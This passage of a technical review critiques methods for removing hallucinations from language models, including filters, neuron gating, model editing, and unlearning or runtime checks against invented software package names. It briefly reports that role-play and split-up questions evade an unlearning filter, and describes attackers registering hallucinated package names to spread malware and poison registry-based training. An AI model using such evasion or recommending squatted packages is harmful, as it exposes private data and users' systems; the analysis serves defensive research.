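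Scoring answers by their similarity to a refusal solves one problem, but it also counts true answers as failures. The experiment puts all 817 TruthfulQA questions in the forget set, even though the original model presumably answered some of them truthfully. A model that answered every question truthfully would score worse than one that refused them all. The results therefore show how well a system can avoid a list of risky questions, but they don't show whether it has become more accurate.

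The errors also remain in the model. Across four benchmarks, the filter caught 93% of the questions it should have blocked, and the rest went to the unchanged model, which can repeat the old mistake. Questions written to evade the filter get through more often. In a test on private facts about real people, it caught 78% of questions that told the model to play a role, but only 41% of those that split the request into pieces. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and over 65%, at the risk of more unnecessary refusals.

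This weakness may matter less for errors than for private or dangerous information, because a person who wants a true answer has no reason to disguise the question. The more serious limitation is that the filter can't find new errors, so somebody has to know about them first. Adding a question takes a fraction of a second, which makes CURaTE well suited to mistakes that users have already reported.

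### Finding the errors from inside the model

Hallucination-Guided Unlearning (HGU), a method by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, searches for false statements. It needs a collection of trusted documents but no list of wrong answers, and it works in four steps.

1. **Choosing prompts.** The method ranks questions by how uncertain the model is about the first token of its reply and how poorly the trusted documents cover the subject. It keeps the top 512 and generates one reply to each.

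2. **Marking unsupported words.** A separate verifier scores how well the documents support the text around each token. The method also runs the model eight times on the same preceding text, each time with some connections randomly switched off, and averages the probability of the token. It combines the two scores as

   h = σ(a × (1 − support) + b × (1 − average probability) − c)

   where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are settings. Tokens with h of at least 0.6 count as hallucinated, and neighbouring ones form a span.

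3. **Tracing the neurons.** For each marked token, the method multiplies every neuron's activity by the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that activity. The size of the product estimates how much the neuron contributed. The method adds up these estimates, giving more weight to tokens with a high h, and selects the top 1% of neurons in each layer.

4. **Turning them down.** Each selected neuron gets a gate γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its activity by 1 − γ. Training adjusts only the gates. It lowers the log-probability of the marked tokens, keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original, and penalises large gates.

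The second step can miss confident errors. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues argue that confident hallucinations are the most revealing, yet their formula gives a token a lower score when the model is sure of it. With a, b and c all set to 4 (values chosen here for illustration), an unsupported word with support of 0.1 and an average probability of 0.3 gets an h of 0.92, and the method marks it. If the probability is 0.95 instead, h falls to 0.45 and the method does not mark it. In their check, the default choice of prompts covered 73% of the confident unsupported spans. Adding prompts chosen for such spans raised this to 78% and barely changed the benchmark scores.

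Lowering the log-probability of "London" is gradient ascent again, applied only to the gates, so the next most likely answer should tend to replace "London". The gates can only weaken a small share of the neurons, which should limit the damage, but nothing trains the model to answer "Brussels".

The main experiments don't test for corrections either. They cover TOFU, the removal of news articles and Harry Potter text, and hazardous and harmful material. TOFU's forget set contains answers that are correct in the benchmark's world. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use the benchmark's reference answers as trusted evidence, though they keep the final test questions separate. A correct statement about Desmet's birthplace would therefore count as supported, so the method should leave it unchanged. It isn't obvious why suppressing unsupported claims would make a model forget supported ones, unless both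 depend on the same neurons.

Their ablation tests, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, suggest that finding hallucinations helps only modestly. Each score below is the average of a utility score and a forgetting score on TOFU, with 10% of the authors in the forget set.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.770 |
| Without the check against trusted documents | 0.751 |
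| Without the repeated runs | 0.747 |
| With randomly chosen prompts | 0.739 |
| With randomly chosen neurons | 0.720 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss, for comparison | 0.747 |

Even with randomly chosen neurons, HGU scored higher than nine of the ten rival methods. Much of its advantage may therefore come from training a few gates under a strong retain loss, regardless of which neurons they control.

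Two other measurements come closer to factual accuracy. TruthfulQA served as a utility check after the model had unlearned harmful replies. HGU raised one of its multiple-choice scores from 43.1 to 43.4, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.4, so the model didn't become measurably more truthful. The other methods all lowered this score.

The second measurement is the share of generated text that the verifier flags as unsupported. In principle this is a much better measure than Yao and colleagues' because a newly invented birthplace of Paris counts as an error, just as the old answer of London did. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report that turning down single traced neurons reduced hallucinations with little loss of utility. They also warn that the flagged share depends on the same verifier that chose the training targets, so it may partly measure how well the model satisfies that verifier.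 Their primary evidence is the benchmark scores, which measure the removal of false statements.

### Supplying the right answer

All these methods avoid collecting correct answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their unlearning method with fine-tuning the same two models on the correct answers to the hallucination questions. The comparison suggests what is lost by not collecting those answers. The second score in the table measures how closely replies to ordinary questions still resemble the original model's.

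| Version | ChatGLM2: quality score | ChatGLM2: similarity on ordinary questions | OPT-1.3B: quality score | OPT-1.3B: similarity on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.70 | 0.46 | −2.88 | 0.46 |
| Unlearning toward neutral replies | −0.13 | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.21 | 0.46 |

(The table omits fluency. For OPT-1.3B, almost the same fluency values appear in the experiments on harmful answers and on knowledge removal, which used different questions, so they may be copying errors.)

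Chen, Wang and colleagues call unlearning and fine-tuning on correct answers comparable. Fine-tuning on correct answers did clearly better on the quality score for ChatGLM2 and slightly worse for OPT-1.3B. It also left replies to ordinary questions as close to the original as before, while unlearning moved them slightly away. The differences are small and rest on 50 samples. But even with equal scores, fine-tuning on correct answers would be more useful, since a correct answer is worth more to a user than "I don't know".

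Model editing is a more precise way to insert an answer than ordinary fine-tuning. It changes selected weights so that a particular question produces a chosen output. A comparison by Bae and colleagues gives an indirect idea of how much damage editing does, because it includes UniErase, which uses editing for unlearning. UniErase first teaches the model a special token that leads to a refusal, then edits the weights so that forget-set questions produce this token first.

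On TOFU, after three rounds of requests covering 20 authors, the results were:

| Method | Overlap with removed answers | Overlap with correct answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| PO | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| UniErase | 0.06 | 0.94 |

UniErase suppressed the removed answers about as well as NPO did, but did roughly a fifth of the damage to answers about other authors. Editing can therefore replace an answer without the large losses that aggressive unlearning causes, at least for a few hundred questions.

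UniErase inserted a refusal, which is easier to insert properly than a true answer. Every forget-set question can lead to the same token, whereas each correction needs its own content and affects other answers. If an edit changes Desmet's birthplace from London to Brussels, the model should also stop calling her English. UniErase also needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. It can't yet handle misconceptions that don't fit this form, which is why Bae and colleagues had to leave it out of their TruthfulQA test.

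A filter could avoid some of these difficulties. CURaTE looks up each question in a store of known problems before it refuses. If someone has supplied the right answer, the same lookup could return it, and the system could refuse only for errors nobody has been able to correct. Bae and colleagues didn't test this. This approach would leave the model's weights unchanged, so other abilities would suffer only when the filter matched the wrong question. The user would then get a confident answer to a question they hadn't asked.

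## Invented software packages checked against a public register

In the experiments on false statements, there was no easy, reliable way to tell whether a model's new answer was true, but software packages are simple to check. Python programmers install other people's code by name from a public register, the Python Package Index (PyPI), so a program can look up every package a model recommends and see whether it exists. If unlearning removes one invented name and the model makes up another, the new name fails the same check and counts as an error, whereas many forgetting scores would count it as a success. Invented names are also a security risk, because an attacker can register one to spread malicious code.

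### How often models invent packages

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (April 2026), Churilov gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages in their answers against PyPI and npm, the public registers for Python and JavaScript.

| Model | Invented names, as a share of all package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
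| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no code for 31.5% of the questions. This lowers the share of its answers that contain an invented package name but doesn't make the names it gives more reliable, so it ranks last on one measure and first on the other.

The questions come from an earlier study that Spracklen also led, which tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they gave, and the open models invented 21.7%. The lowest rate for any model was 3.59%.

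Spracklen and colleagues cite Churilov's study for their claim that rates have not improved since then. This is about right for commercial models but not for open models, or at least not for the best of them, since DeepSeek V3.2 now does as well as its commercial rivals. Churilov tested only one open model and makes no claim about smaller ones.

The new figures may even overstate the commercial models' improvement since 2024. Churilov removed several kinds of false alarm from the count, mostly names that are correct in an import statement but differ from the name of the package. For example, a program that uses the package "opencv-python" imports it as "cv2". These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, but the 2024 averages don't include them. Without them, the five models ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%, which is no improvement on the 2024 average of 5.2%. The questions may also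 have been in the models' training data, since the earlier study published them in January 2025.

How often models invent packages depends heavily on the prompts. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that they invented packages at rates of 0 to 10% on routine coding prompts and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to provoke inventions. A starting rate of 20% or more in an unlearning experiment therefore reflects difficult prompts, not everyday use.

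### Partial model collapse

Spracklen and colleagues developed Adaptive Unlearning to remove these errors. It extends a method called partial model collapse. Model collapse happens when developers repeatedly train a model on its own output. Rare answers disappear and the text eventually becomes repetitive, which normally ruins the model. Partial model collapse causes this deliberately, but only for prompts whose answers should change.

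For each of these prompts, the current model writes several answers, a scoring function picks one, and training makes that answer more likely. The changed model then writes the next set of answers. Each round maximises

λ × log p(retain-set answers) + log p(selected answers)

The unwanted answer disappears because the scoring function doesn't select it, though training never pushes directly against it. If every round of training worked perfectly, the model would eventually give only the highest-scoring answers.

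Gradient ascent makes an unwanted answer less likely, so the model's next most likely answer takes its place. Partial model collapse instead trains the model towards an answer selected by a scoring function. But partial model collapse needs a fixed list of prompts, and no such list exists for invented packages.

### Adaptive Unlearning, step by step

Spracklen and colleagues started with 20 coding tasks, chosen because the original model named both real and invented packages in response. Training then repeats these steps:

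1. **Sampling.** The current model writes five pieces of code for each task.
2. **Checking.** The model answers two follow-up questions, one about which packages the code requires and one about which would be useful for the task. A program looks up each name in a fixed copy of PyPI.
3. **Sorting the tokens.** Each token goes into one of three classes: real package names, invented package names, and everything else.
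4. **Training on a stored batch.** The model trains on the same labelled answers several times before it writes new ones.
5. **Rewording.** Once none of the sampled answers to a prompt contains an invented name, or after five rounds, the model rewrites the prompt. The task and the packages it needs stay the same, but the wording changes. Each rewrite starts from the original prompt, so the versions don't drift away from the task.

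In an example from the paper, a user asks for a plotting script, and the model writes one that imports the real package "matplotlib" and the invented package "quickplot". It might then answer the follow-up question with "The code requires matplotlib and quickplot."

| Tokens | Class | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "matplotlib" | Real name | Ordinary prediction error, weight 1.00 | More likely |
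| "quickplot" | Invented name | NPO, weight 1.25 | Less likely |
| "The code requires", "and", the full stop | Everything else | Ordinary prediction error, weight 1.00 | Stays likely |

NPO pushes less strongly as suppression takes effect, which should limit the damage, but the words that aren't being suppressed need a training loss too. An early version had no loss on those words, and the model became much worse at coding and failed to stop writing.

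As printed, the formula applies the same loss and weight to real names and everything else, so the three classes are in effect two unless the code averages the loss within each class. The loss on the remaining words uses words from the current model, so its reference point changes as the model changes, although Spracklen and colleagues say this loss anchors the model to its original behaviour. Only the NPO loss uses the unchanged original model as a reference.

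Repeated sampling matters because suppressing one invented package can make another more likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model names the real package "matplotlib" with a probability of 0.50 and two invented ones, "quickplot" and "easyplot", with 0.30 and 0.20. If training removes only "quickplot" and the others keep their proportions, "matplotlib" rises to 0.71 and "easyplot" to 0.29. "easyplot" will then probably appear in the model's next answers, fail the check and become a target too. Ordinary unlearning with a fixed forget set would miss "easyplot".

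The model proposes package names and the register shows which ones are real, so training can reinforce real packages without anyone writing a list of correct answers for each task. In the paper's example of a prompt about web frameworks, the probabilities of the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" fell from high to almost zero, while those of "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" rose from almost zero to near certainty.

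### Results

Spracklen and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for programming. The larger has 16 billion parameters but uses about 2.4 billion for each token. The table shows what share of the package names the model listed were invented, and its average score on four sets of coding problems.

| Method | 7B: invented names | 7B: coding | 16B: invented names | 16B: coding |
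|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 13.75% | 77.35 |
| NPO | 14.17% | 66.07 | 17.58% | 76.17 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.65 | 16.66% | 67.82 |
| Adaptive Unlearning, suppression only | 12.42% | 68.70 | 7.11% | 61.97 |
| Adaptive Unlearning, reinforcement only | 12.06% | 68.12 | 24.08% | 63.95 |
| Adaptive Unlearning, full method | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

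On the 7B model, the full method cut the share of package names that were invented by 88% without lowering the average coding score. On the 16B model, it cut the share by 78%, but the coding score fell by about four points. Spracklen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the larger model learns less consistently because each token trains only some of its parameters.

Gradient ascent removed two thirds of the 7B model's invented package names and half of the 16B model's, and it hardly affected coding in either. This contradicts the dilemma Spracklen and colleagues describe, in which aggressive unlearning harms utility. Coding probably survived because the training lowered the probability of only the invented names, not whole answers, and made just ten passes over a single batch. In most of the experiments where gradient ascent destroyed a model, the training lowered the probability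 of every token and ran for much longer. The results don't show whether more training would have removed more invented names or ruined the model.

Partial model collapse did the most damage of the three rival methods, even though it never directly lowers an answer's probability. Training a model on selected samples of its own output can evidently harm it as much as aggressive unlearning.

### Was the comparison fair?

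Adaptive Unlearning was also trained more than the competing methods on the 7B model. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was five times that of gradient ascent, NPO and partial model collapse. The versions with only suppression or only reinforcement used the same low learning rate as the competing methods, and their results come from a much earlier point in training. Spracklen and colleagues say these two versions differ from the full method only in the missing loss, but their list of settings contradicts this.

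At 16B, the suppression-only version trained for about as long as the full method and at a higher learning rate. Its rate of invented packages was nearly as low, at 7.11% compared with 6.13%, but its coding average was 11 points lower. Reinforcement may therefore help mainly by protecting coding ability, while longer training or a higher learning rate may account for some of the drop in inventions. The experiment can't separate these effects.

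Repeating the training on stored answers seems to help. The 7B model invented 13.8% of its package names with one pass per batch, 4.0% with 14 passes and 5.7% with 20. The main run also used 20 passes but reached 2.56%, so results can differ by about three points between runs with similar settings. Spracklen and colleagues don't give error ranges.

Rewording also lowered the rate, but it is similarly unclear by how much. The rate without rewording is 12.7% in the description of the method and 10.7% in the report of the experiment. It fell to 3.9% with six rewordings, then rose to 6.3% with ten.

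### New wording, familiar tasks

Spracklen and colleagues tested the model on 40 prompts that ChatGPT wrote by rewording each of the 20 training tasks twice. They describe these prompts as unseen, but the model had already trained on every task, usually in several wordings, and had learned which packages were real for that task. The test shows that the improvement holds when a task is reworded, but not how often the model invents packages for a new task.

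The check also shows only that a name exists. In the web framework example, the request is for high performance at large scale, but one of the two names that rose to near certainty is "wsgiref", a simple reference implementation that comes with Python. It passes the check but is a poor answer. A model could invent fewer names by recommending a few famous packages for everything.

The coding benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because they mostly test short functions that need no outside packages. Spracklen and colleagues don't report how many packages the models listed before and after unlearning, or how often they listed none.

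### Drift outside the target

Spracklen and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predictions had moved from the original model's. On the 7B model, the full method moved predictions by 0.08 on code, 1.42 on questions about packages and 0.99 on general instructions. They emphasise that the shift was 18 times as large on packages as on code, and conclude that the change is isolated to the target.

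The figure for general instructions doesn't fit that conclusion. It is about 70% as large as the figure for packages, and almost 15 times the drift that gradient ascent caused on the same instructions. Even by their preferred ratio, the full method is the least targeted of the four on this model:

| Method (7B) | Drift on code | Drift on instructions | Drift on packages | Packages compared with code |
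|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 49 to 1 |
| NPO | 0.019 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 41 to 1 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 60 to 1 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 0.080 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 18 to 1 |

Drift in a model's predictions doesn't reliably show how much ability it has lost. Partial model collapse barely changed predictions on code, yet the model lost 15 points on the coding benchmarks, while Adaptive Unlearning changed them much more with no loss on the benchmarks. The drift on general instructions may therefore be harmless, but nobody has tested that. A package check or coding benchmark would not reveal, for example, whether the model now makes up more facts about people.

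### Fewer inventions or fewer packages

Model editing can correct a birthplace by inserting the one right answer, but many packages may suit a task. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead try to shift a model's general preference from invented package names to real ones.

Their method, BOUND, first calculates which parts of the network most affect this preference, then trains small add-on modules in the top five. The loss has three terms, which make the real names from the model's earlier answers more likely, make the invented ones less likely, and keep other predictions close to the original model's. Each edit uses 50 prompts that often lead the model to invent names.

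Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested BOUND on three open models with between 7 and 8 billion parameters. The average share of invented package names fell from 44.6% to 9.0% on the prompts used for the edit, and from 44.2% to 15.3% on several hundred other prompts for each model. These other prompts are a stricter test than Spracklen and colleagues' rewordings, because they weren't written as variations of the training tasks.

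They also counted the answers that contained at least one real package. The next table gives averages over the three models with one part of the loss removed at a time. The figures for the unedited models come from the full set of test prompts, and the others from a sample of 100.

| Version | Invented share of names | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44.2% | 80.5% |
| BOUND | 15.1% | 82.5% |
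| Without reinforcement of real names | 3.3% | 15.1% |
| Without suppression of invented names | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Without the term that protects other predictions | 56.4% | 40.0% |

Without reinforcement, the models invented very few packages because they had mostly stopped naming packages. One model, Qwen3, named none. In this case, suppression led to answers without usable content rather than new fabrications, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't say whether those answers were refusals, blanks or noise. This version would rank best in the table if judged only by its rate of invention.

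With two rival methods, ordinary fine-tuning and an older editing method called ROME, Llama 3.1 stopped inventing package names when asked for install commands, but it also gave almost no real ones. Spracklen and colleagues' low rate of invented names could come with a smaller loss of real ones, and they don't give the count of real packages needed to check.

Reinforcement without suppression made the models worse than before. But ordinary fine-tuning on lists of real packages reduced inventions on new prompts by 38% on average, so the failure may be specific to BOUND's small modules. Reinforcement may have taught the models to write longer lists without teaching them which names belong there.

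BOUND's effect was also weaker outside the kind of question used in its training. When the models wrote code instead of recommending packages, the share of invented names fell by 12.8%, compared with 34.0% for install commands. This casts doubt on how far Spracklen and colleagues' 88% figure applies to actual programs, because they counted the names in answers to follow-up questions, not the imports in the code.

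The edits did little damage to the models' coding ability. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by about 1.4 percentage points for two models and rose by 0.6 for the third.

### Checking names as the model writes

A system can also apply the register while the model is running, without changing its weights. PackMonitor (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scans the output for the command "pip install". When the command appears in a block of code, the program checks every possible next token against a list of about 700,000 package names. If a token can't lead to a listed name, the program sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

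The monitor makes invented names impossible in install commands, and their measured rate was zero for all five models tested. Without the monitor, the rate for DeepSeek-Coder was 8.4%. Each response took 7% to 28% longer with the monitor. HumanEval scores didn't change, as expected, since the monitor acts only after an install command.

Liu, Liu and colleagues contrast Adaptive Unlearning with the ordinary fine-tuning in an earlier study led by Spracklen. Fine-tuning lowered the rate at which DeepSeek-Coder invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. Adaptive Unlearning reached a similar rate on a related model without reducing its coding ability. Even if the comparison with its closest rivals is uneven, the method clearly improves on the fine-tuning result.

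The monitor also has a replacement problem, because the most likely permitted continuation replaces a blocked token. Suppose the model has already written "quick" on the way to "quickplot". The monitor lets it continue only to a registered name that starts with those letters, and that package may have nothing to do with plotting. Unlike an invented name, which would have failed on installation, a real but unsuitable package installs without an error. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid name may not produce a working program, but they didn't measure how well the packages suited the tasks.

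The guarantee covers only install commands in a chat, not import statements, requirements files, or coding agents that work through many steps. In the plotting example, the monitor would block "pip install quickplot" but allow "import quickplot", and a user might then try to install the missing package by hand.

Spracklen and colleagues argue that training is better than checking because checks need access to the register, slow down every answer, and may force the model to try again and invent another name. PackMonitor avoids most of these problems because it uses a stored copy of the register, never restarts an answer, and adds about half a second at most. Training still has an advantage when people run a downloaded model without a checker, and it can affect kinds of output that the monitor doesn't cover. Where someone controls how the model runs, a monitor is the more dependable way to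 prevent invented names in install commands. The two can be used together, and a model that rarely invents packages would leave fewer names for the monitor to replace.

### When an invented name becomes real

All three approaches assume that a registered name is safe. If an attacker registers "quickplot", the checking step in Adaptive Unlearning classes it as real instead of invented, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise using a copy of the register audited for such names.

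In Churilov's data, 25 of the 2,282 names that the five models had invented appeared on a register within about six months, and at least one of the 25 contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registers removed it. An attacker needs only a few popular invented names, and all five models had 104 invented names in common.

BOUND offers partial protection against attackers who register invented names. Liu, Zhao and colleagues count a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, so a name registered later still counts as invented. The rule also rejects legitimate packages first released after the cutoff, but the model could hardly have known about those.

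Raj and Sahu add a second check for names that exist in the register. A classifier estimates the risk from ten features of the name and its register entry. This check requires judgement about which packages look suspicious, so it lacks the certainty that made package names a convenient test.

A stored list of package names is easier to correct than a trained model. When a register removes a malicious package, the operator of a monitor can delete its name from the list the same day, but a model that has learned to recommend the package needs another round of unlearning.
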